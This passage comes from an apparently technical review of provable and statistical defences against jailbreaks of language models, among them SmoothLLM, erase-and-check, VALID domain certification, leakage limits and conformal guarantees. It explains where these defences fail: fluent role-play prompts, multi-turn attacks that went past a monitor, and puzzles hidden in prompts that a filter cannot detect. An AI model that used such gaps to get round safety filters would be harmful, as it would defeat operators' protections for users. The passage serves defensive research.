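*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the vote to the model's answers. It makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer harmful or harmless. The user gets one of the answers with the majority label.

Many attacks that add an optimized string stop working if a few of its characters change. The certificate assumes a sharp cutoff, so that an attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added string are different and succeeds otherwise. From k, the lengths of the prompt and the added string, and the number of changed characters, Robey and colleagues calculate α, the probability that altering one copy breaks the attack. With N copies, the chance that the defence succeeds is

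Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t)  for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, the defence succeeds if at least five produce a harmless answer. This happens about 99.4% of the time if α = 0.8, 62% if α = 0.5, and only 0.006% if α = 0.05. Voting amplifies the more likely outcome for a single copy, so it helps if most copies break the attack and hurts if most do not.

For added strings, α can easily be high. In the Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string, so changing 10% of the prompt's characters alters about nine in the string on average. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of the main attack that uses such strings from 98% to below 1% on the open model Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2.

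A semantic attack has no added string to damage, and a model can usually understand a fluent request with a few typos. The certificate does not apply, and α may be close to zero if the model would answer the undamaged prompt. SmoothLLM still halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, and reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The defence can help against some fluent prompts, although the theorem doesn't show how much.

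The sharp cutoff is doubtful even for added strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that attack success declines gradually as more characters change. They instead assume that an attack still works with probability at most ε after at least k changes. In one example with Llama 2, their measurements suggest a success rate below 5% after six changes.

This is more realistic, but ε comes from tests of particular attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR would need a higher k for the same ε. If an attacker finds a prompt that survives more damage than those tested, the calculated guarantee no longer holds.

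Random typos also make harmless prompts harder to understand. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) instead rewrites the copies in seven ways: correcting spelling, changing verb tenses, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small additional model learns which changes to use for each prompt, and the system takes a vote over the answers.

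Semantic smoothing has no certificate. Ji and colleagues expect a summary to remove the fictional setting that some jailbreaks rely on, but a rewrite that preserves the meaning of a harmful request may preserve the attack too. In their tests, the method gave strong protection against PAIR and other automated attacks, and in a later version Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) reported the same for jailbreaks written by hand.

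### An audit with fluent prompts

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defences on semantic attacks. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and ran the tests on six open models. The audit produced 13,800 records, including repeated tests with different settings and a separate set of conversations.

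Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption behind each defence and what they expected to see if semantic attacks violated it. The table gives the attack success rates for five of the defences. Self-denoised smoothing hides some words, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote. The perplexity filter looks for improbable text.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
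|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

None of the defences helped much on average. For erase-and-check, the mean was 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this, because a role-play prompt usually has no separate string at the end that erase-and-check could remove to reveal a plain harmful request.

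The results do not refute the theorems. The erase-and-check theorem applies to a recognized harmful prompt with a limited addition, and the SmoothLLM theorem applies to an added string that stops working after k changes. The audit's prompts generally don't meet these conditions, so the theorems guarantee nothing about them.

The comparison between defences is much weaker evidence. Four of the six models refused every prompt even with no defence, so the averages depend mostly on Phi-4 and Granite. Many of the differences are also small. Even Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, which is not very convincing among 30 comparisons.

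The erase-and-check results suggest how noisy the measurements may be. The procedure can only block prompts, so it should not make a model answer prompts it would otherwise refuse. Yet the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%. This presumably reflects randomness in the model's answers or something about how the audit ran or scored the tests, and other differences of this size could have the same cause. The fall from 56% to 28% for Granite under self-denoised smoothing is harder to explain this way.

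Pratap and colleagues also used prompts already in circulation and did not adapt them to any of the defences, so the table does not show the worst case.

The sixth defence was a monitor for attacks spread over several messages. It read each conversation after every turn, added up the evidence of harm, and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold. This kind of rule is proven to detect a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the evidence score tends to rise once an attack begins and to fall in harmless conversations.

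In 6,000 conversations of four turns each, 42.10% ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised no alarm in 87.89% of these. It raised an alarm in 15.1% of the other conversations, so an alarm was slightly more likely when the attack had not succeeded. The individual messages looked harmless, so the scores that the rule added up were low.

This is a poor result for a monitor meant to detect such attacks, but its original developers had not specified a stopping rule, so Pratap and colleagues chose one. Another rule might have done better. They also ran no multi-turn attacks without the monitor, so the 42.10% does not show whether the monitor prevented any attacks.

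### Which inputs the newer certificates cover

Certificates from 2025 and 2026 use better mathematics and apply to newer models. The most important difference between them for a misuse attacker is the perturbation set each one covers.

*Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers prompts with a few changed or added tokens. It smooths a harmfulness detector by averaging its scores over random copies of a prompt, then calculates the lowest average that any altered prompt in the set could get. The paper treats this as a packing problem. Each random copy has one probability of being generated from the original prompt and another of being generated from the altered one. The detector's average score on the original limits which copies it could be flagging. In the worst case, it flags mainly copies that are likely to come from the original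 but unlikely to come from the altered prompt.

Using GPT-4o as the detector, Chen and colleagues certified robustness to an average of 2.02 changed tokens or an added string of 6.41 tokens on AdvBench. AdvBench's harmful prompts average about 16 tokens by Kumar and colleagues' count, so an attacker could leave the certified set with little rewording. Chen and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the detector than its average score.

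They also point out that a much larger guarantee could be undesirable. An added string of 20 tokens can contain an instruction not to answer the harmful question, and the guarantee should not then prevent a detector from changing its label. The certified digit classifier in the image section made a similar error by keeping its answer after the correct one had changed. Erase-and-check would also reject a request cancelled in this way, but for a misuse safeguard this is only an unnecessary refusal.

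Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide part of the user's message but keep the developer's fixed instructions intact. They train the model to work with incomplete prompts, then take a vote. In tests on Llama 3, attacks that optimize a string succeeded 1.2% of the time with the defence and 84.2% without it.

Their certificate is meant to cover up to R changed tokens in the user's message. If P₀ is the chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens, the algorithm requires

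p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P₀

This condition is too weak. Suppose a message has four tokens, each copy keeps one, and three of the four tokens lead to a refusal. For two changed tokens, P₀ is 1/2, so the condition only requires the winner's lead to be above 0. The actual lead is 1/2, so the algorithm would issue a certificate. But an attacker could replace two of the tokens that lead to a refusal and turn a 3–1 vote for refusing into a 3–1 vote for answering. For the certificate to hold, the lead has to exceed 2(1 − P₀), as in the masking example above. The error affects the certified distances but not the test results on Llama 3.

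*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a certificate that covers added strings of a fixed length. Earlier certificates of this kind count only how many tokens change, but this certificate also measures how far each token moves in the model's numerical representation of words. It can therefore treat a change to a similar word as smaller than a change to an unrelated one. This makes the guarantee more precise, but it still holds only if the attacker leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

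*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the meaning-preservation rule explicit. It is mainly concerned with minor changes, such as synonym substitutions, that can cause a language model to give a wrong answer. The method discards randomly altered copies of the input whose meaning differs too much from the original, which allows tighter bounds to be proved. The paper also tests the method as a defence against jailbreaks, where an attacker has much less reason to keep to synonyms.

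Models that take both pictures and text can produce a different sentence every time, so it is unclear what a vote should count. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by sorting each answer into a category, such as harmful or harmless, before the vote. They also account for sorting mistakes, provided the error rate stays below a known limit. Although the vote counts categories of output, the certificate still covers only inputs within a certain distance of a given input.

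None of these perturbation sets includes a prompt that an attacker writes from scratch.

### Where neighbourhood certificates are useful

A neighbourhood certificate works well if the harmful text is already known. Suppose people copy a scam message and add a few random words at the end to get past a filter. If the filter recognizes the original message, erase-and-check is guaranteed to catch every copy whose added text is within a length limit. This is similar to matching uploads against known harmful pictures.

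The same approach could help with jailbreaks that people share. The prompts in the August 2026 audit came from public sources, so a developer could train a filter to recognize them. A whole role-play prompt would serve as P, and the certificate would cover that prompt with limited additions. People who paste a prompt they found online probably outnumber people who can write a new one.

These certificates also suit cases where the attacker cannot choose most of the input. For example, an attacker might insert a few words into a document that another person gives to a chatbot. A limit on the number of changed tokens makes sense here because the attacker does not control the rest of the document. The threat model of Cheng and colleagues, in which an attacker makes limited changes to a harmless prompt, fits this tampering better than it fits a user who writes the whole prompt.

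Many people change an input without intending an attack, by making typos, using different spellings or pasting text from a program that alters a few characters. If the changes are small enough, a two-sided certificate can guarantee that a moderation filter treats the altered text like the original.

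## Guarantees that hold for every input

A proof against misuse has to show that harmful output is limited whatever the user types. A certificate that covers only prompts close to a known one can't show this, because an attacker can start with a different prompt. One alternative is to prove a limit, independent of the prompt, on the probability of each possible answer.

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) do this for chatbots with a narrow purpose. A health service's chatbot, for example, should answer questions about health and never explain how to commit tax fraud. They count off-topic text as forbidden if an attacker would want it or if it could do harm. Nonsense is off-topic but usually harmless, so they leave it out. A love poem might count as forbidden, because the health service would be paying for a use unrelated to health.

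### Limits on individual answers

Given a prompt x, a chatbot M has some probability of producing any particular answer y, written M(y | x). An atomic certificate is a limit on this probability that holds for every prompt:

M(y | x) ≤ ε_y  for every x

A domain certificate applies one limit, ε, to all forbidden answers. Since nobody can list them all, Emde and colleagues calculate ε for a finite collection. A developer can still calculate a limit, ε_y, for an answer outside the collection, but that limit may be higher than ε.

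They suggest choosing ε according to how often the operator could tolerate a forbidden answer. A service that handles ten requests a second gets about 315 million a year, so for one forbidden answer a year they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. But ε limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, so if there are 1,000 of them, the limit on the probability of getting at least one of them could be 1,000 times as high.

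### How VALID works

Their algorithm, VALID, combines a capable language model L with a much smaller guide model G, trained only on permitted text. It has four steps:

1. L writes an answer y to the user's prompt x.
2. The software calculates G(y), the probability that the guide would write y without seeing the prompt.
3. If L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), the user gets the answer. N is the number of tokens in y, and k sets how strict the test is.
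4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T attempts in total. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

With k = 5, VALID accepts an answer if L's probability for each token is, on average, up to 32 times G's. The allowance for the whole answer has to grow with length because small differences per token multiply. Suppose L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to tokens in an on-topic answer and 0.01 to tokens in an off-topic one. After ten tokens, L's probability is about 1,000 times G's for the on-topic answer and 10 billion times G's for the off-topic one. With k = 2, which allows a factor of 4 per token, VALID accepts the on-topic answer and rejects the off-topic one at any length.

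Emde and colleagues prove that the complete system M satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)  for every x

If a prompt makes L(y | x) higher than 2^(kN) · G(y), VALID always rejects y. Otherwise, L has at most a 2^(kN) · G(y) chance of writing y on each attempt. There are at most T attempts, which proves that the chance of VALID returning y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound does not depend on the prompt, so it holds whether an attacker uses gibberish, a fluent story or a prompt unlike any other.

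Attackers normally design a jailbreak to make the harmful answer as likely as possible, but VALID rejects an answer that becomes too likely. An attacker who wants a particular forbidden answer therefore needs a prompt that makes L unlikely to write it, and succeeds only if L writes it anyway.

For example, take a forbidden answer of 20 tokens with G(y) = 10⁻⁶⁰, which is an average probability of one in 1,000 per token. With k = 5 and T = 5, the bound is

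2¹⁰⁰ · 5 · 10⁻⁶⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁰

Someone who sent a billion prompts a second for the age of the universe would have less than a 1% chance of ever receiving that exact answer.

### The cost in refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects.

| Permitted text | Large model | Guide model's parameters | Forbidden text in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million | Film reviews, the Bible and other text |
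| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | Other news topics, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions and answers | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography |

With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of on-topic answers, the limit ε_y was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the forbidden answers on all three subjects. On the medical task, the typical limit was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability that L gave the same answer after an ordinary prompt. The improvement over an unprotected model under attack is probably even larger, since a jailbreak would make these answers more likely.

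A domain certificate is harder to get because it depends on the worst answer in the collection. For ε = 10⁻⁵, VALID rejected 15% of on-topic medical answers when L had one attempt. That value of ε is still a fairly loose limit, because if an attacker sent all 315 million requests in the earlier example, the certificate would allow one particular forbidden answer to appear about 3,150 times a year.

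With tighter limits, VALID rejects more correct answers. Without VALID, the large model answered 73.4% of questions correctly on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research. Emde and colleagues then counted a question as correct only if VALID also accepted the correct answer written out in full. The score fell to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

The results were much worse on medical and science exam questions. The score was 37.1% at ε = 1 and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The first setting guarantees nothing, because no probability is higher than 1. The guide was trained on research questions, so it assigned low probabilities to many correct exam answers. Emde and colleagues think training it on exam questions would help.

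Giving L more attempts reduces refusals without loosening the bound much. Five attempts roughly halved the share of on-topic medical requests that VALID rejected, except at the strictest settings, and made the bound only five times looser.

A small specialized model used alone would be simpler but less capable. In a toy character-sorting task, a small model trained only on permitted examples produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger model.

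### The same content in other words

The limit of 6 × 10⁻³⁰ applies to one exact string, but a paraphrase would serve the attacker just as well. A limit on the probability of the harmful content therefore has to be the sum of the limits for every string that conveys it. If 10³⁰ strings convey it and each has the same limit, the total is about 6, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

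A 20-token answer would need about 32 interchangeable choices at every position to have that many versions. With only three choices at each position, there would be about 3.5 billion versions and the total would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is still an excellent guarantee. But nobody knows how many versions there are or what probability the guide assigns to each.

For harmful answers of N tokens, the sum of the limits is

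2^(kN) · T · G(F)

where G(F) is the total probability that the guide writes any of them. In the example, the sum is below 1 only if G(F) is below about 1.6 × 10⁻³¹. To establish this by sampling, a developer would have to generate more than 10³¹ answers. Emde and colleagues consider the sum intractable, because there are too many forbidden strings and nobody can describe the set precisely. They therefore report the worst single answer.

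VALID's proof is about strings, but the harm comes from their content. To get a useful guarantee from VALID, researchers would therefore have to determine which outputs do the same harm, just as the meaning-preservation rule requires them to determine which inputs mean the same as the original.

The same string can also mean different things depending on the question it answers. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to how often to file a tax return but bad advice on how often to shower. The guide cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not receive the question, and if it did, the attacker could influence it.

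Other researchers measure the total probability of harm, but for one prompt at a time. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines a prompt's harmful reachability as the probability that a judge would consider a randomly sampled continuation harmful. This probability covers every harmful wording that the judge recognizes. A model that refuses a prompt in one test may still have a substantial chance of giving a harmful answer to the same prompt in the next.

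*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates rigorous bounds on the probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a sample. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, the method gives 95% confidence that the probability of harm is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion harmless samples. Nazeri and colleagues also search the answers most likely to be harmful, which lets them prove a lower bound on a small risk. A lower bound can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

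These bounds cover all the harmful answers to a single prompt, while VALID limits a single answer across all prompts. Preventing misuse requires a bound that covers all harmful answers across all prompts.

### Narrow services and general assistants

VALID works best when permitted and forbidden text look very different. A guide trained on medical answers assigns an extremely low probability to a plan for tax fraud, so the bound for that plan is very low. A small model can serve as the guide because this doesn't require understanding fraud.

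A general assistant has to discuss chemistry, write crime novels and repair code. Its guide would need training on all these subjects, and would then assign fairly high probability to many harmful answers because they share vocabulary and sentence patterns with the training text. A stricter test would also block many useful answers. This happens even within medicine when the style of the text changes, as the exam questions show.

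The certificate also provides little protection against harm within the permitted subject. A safe dose and a dangerous one may differ by a single digit, and Emde and colleagues expect that the guide usually could not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A certified health chatbot might reliably refuse to help with tax fraud and still give bad medical advice.

An attacker may also try to get a forbidden answer past the test by making L include text to which the guide assigns a high probability. Emde and colleagues think this would be difficult because the attacker cannot see the guide's probabilities. The bound would still hold if the attack succeeded, but it is of little use if the guide assigns a high probability to the whole answer.

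The narrowest services can have a much simpler guarantee. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al.) points out that a service can limit a model to answers approved in advance. If a bank's chatbot can only choose among 500 replies that staff have read, no prompt can make it write anything else. This guarantee covers content as well as strings, but it makes the chatbot much less useful.

Even approved replies can reveal information. Suppose a service answers only "yes" or "no", but answers truthfully using all the information in the model. An attacker can then pick out one possibility from about a million with twenty questions. A guarantee against this kind of misuse has to cover what the attacker learns from all the answers together.

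### Limiting what the answers reveal

In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues turn their measure of leakage, described earlier, into a safety requirement. For a forbidden question, the expected leakage from n answers must satisfy

expected leakage ≤ ε  for any n questions

The attacker may choose any questions, so this guarantee also holds for every input. It covers an attacker who splits a goal into harmless-looking questions, and it must hold for every starting belief the developer thinks an attacker might have.

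Their example of a mechanism that meets the requirement is random refusal. The service returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. To keep the expected leakage from one question below ε₁, it sets

t = ε₁ / (the largest expected leakage from any single question)

or 1 if this is higher than 1. Under certain conditions, n questions then leak at most n · ε₁. The conditions exclude answers that reveal more together than separately. For example, one answer might be a random number and another might be a secret code plus that number. Neither reveals the code alone, but the two together do. Glukhov and colleagues' general bound has an extra term for such cases.

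Suppose the most revealing answer leaks about 1.15, as in the earlier multiple-choice example. To limit expected total leakage to 0.5 over 50 questions, the service can allow only 0.01 per question, so t is about 0.9%. Honest users would get an answer to fewer than one question in 100. Glukhov and colleagues show that the service's value to these users falls in the same proportion.

An attacker who asked the most revealing question 50 times would still get at least one answer about 35% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee because the guarantee limits average leakage, which would be about 0.4. The guarantee also assumes the attacker can ask only 50 questions, so it would be much weaker against someone with several accounts.

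A better mechanism than random refusal might let users learn more, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all such mechanisms. Users can learn a lot only if what they want to know is sufficiently different from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answers would make an attacker more confident of something permissible. A history student might hardly notice the restriction, while someone studying an area of biology close to the forbidden knowledge could learn much less.

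A developer would also struggle to calculate t, because it depends on the most revealing question anybody could ask. The forbidden answer is easy to specify in a multiple-choice test. But for a request to write malware, the forbidden answers could include every string that contains a working program, so the problem of listing harmful strings arises again.

### What separate filters cannot guarantee

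Some researchers have tried to prove that certain guarantees are impossible. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter must allow everything or nothing, but their result assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes. They note that language models often make mistakes in calculations, but a model that can run computer programs may well satisfy the assumption.

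Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters that are separate from the model. Their main result relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even on a powerful computer. They construct a model that can find such a puzzle hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt, solve it and follow the harmful instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

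The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter cannot inspect the model's internals. Ball and colleagues argue that filters are usually much faster than the model. A developer with a filter as powerful as the model could use it in place of the model, and would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

The main reason to doubt that the theorem applies to real chatbots is that Ball and colleagues built its model for the proof, and they concede that it may behave in a contrived way. They have shown that fast prompt filters cannot protect some possible models, but not that any current chatbot is one of them. They reply that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to serious attacks, including a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. They also prove versions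 of the theorem that cover slower filters, but these require a model that cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read both the prompt and the answer. For every model, there is another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This proof constructs the standard of harm as well as the model, and the filter has no direct access to that standard. The result is therefore most relevant when harm is hard to recognize. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers.

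VALID's bound would still hold for every string such a model could generate, but it would be too loose to help, because the guide would assign harmful answers about the same probability as ordinary ones.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Such a filter must preserve the meaning of innocent prompts, so here the meaning-preservation rule restricts the defender. If a hidden signal can survive every edit the filter is allowed to make, an attacker can use it to get an instruction through. The proof draws on research on watermarks, which are hidden marks meant to survive editing.

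They conclude that safety requires access to the inside of the model. The production classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested reads the protected model's internal activity, so the main theorem does not rule it out, but that does not prove that it works for every prompt.

### Guarantees for typical prompts

Statistical guarantees are much easier to obtain if the prompts come from a fixed source. A developer collects a calibration set of prompts, measures how often the system fails on them, and adjusts it until the failure rate is low enough. With a correction for chance, the developer can then state, with a chosen level of confidence, that

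Pr[harmful output] ≤ α  for a prompt drawn at random from the same source

Conformal risk control methods need no assumptions about how the model works, but they require exchangeability, which roughly means that the new prompts and the calibration prompts were equally likely to arrive in any order.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) uses conformal methods to limit the risk of a system that checks a model's answer claim by claim during generation. A developer can calculate the risk for given settings, or choose a risk level and find settings that meet it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) presents a method for choosing the written instructions for a language model that acts as a safeguard. Earlier methods picked the instructions with the best average score. The new method can keep using results from the calibration data to generate and test candidates, and still provide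 a guarantee for the instructions it selects.

An attacker chooses prompts deliberately rather than drawing them at random. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (August 2026) reports results for a classifier trained on ordinary prompts to sort them into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was right on 78.5% of ordinary prompts but only 59.1% of adversarial rewrites. The rewrites kept the underlying request, so even an attacker who follows something close to the meaning-preservation rule can produce prompts outside the distribution that the guarantee assumes.

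The conformal method in that study still achieved its guaranteed coverage on the rewrites, so its set of possible categories included the right one as often as required, though it did this less efficiently. A method that keeps adjusting can therefore cope with some changes in the prompts, but coverage is an average over many prompts, and an attacker may need only one failure.

Even if the prompts don't change, an average can hide an attacker's success. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and all the attacks succeed. The overall rate of harmful output is then 0.01%, so the system easily meets a 1% limit. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can also keep using it.

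Testing on adversarial prompts helps, but the result still depends on which prompts the researchers choose. *BEAVER* (2025) drew 300 prompts at random from a distribution for each of several tasks. In one privacy task, it counted a prompt as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in that task's distribution were risky for each of the five models. This is strong evidence that the models are unsafe, but a low figure would be much weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker could use prompts from outside the distribution.

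Services with a narrow purpose can use similar methods to detect off-topic requests. *SCOPE* (2026) uses ordinary traffic to set a threshold, then raises an alarm when enough evidence of off-topic use builds up over several requests. It worked best when the subject changed substantially. It statistically controls false alarms, which protects honest users from unnecessary blocking but does not guarantee that the system will catch an attacker.

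### Removing knowledge from the training data

If a model has never learned a dangerous fact and can't infer it, no prompt can extract that fact. Removing such material from the training data is therefore a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognizing attacks. VALID applies the same idea to its guide model, which is trained only on permitted text and so assigns low probability to forbidden answers.

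*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusal training or switch off a separate filter. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get help applying them.

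Filtering dangerous documents out of a model's training data does not guarantee that no input will draw out dangerous knowledge. A developer has to decide which documents are dangerous, and a filter that looks for obviously harmful ones may leave the same knowledge scattered across many harmless ones. Researchers test whether the knowledge is gone by asking the model questions, but they may not ask the one that would reveal it.

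The Chinese company Moonshot has tried to limit its model's hacking skills in a similar way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Moonshot also described how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write programs that exploit security flaws. But Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its test results until the weights came out.

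The two experiments are not directly comparable. Maier explains that the new model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. Removing data at that stage does not erase what the base model has already learned. Hacking also relies heavily on ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to improve, while a model without specialized facts about biological weapons can still be useful for most other work.
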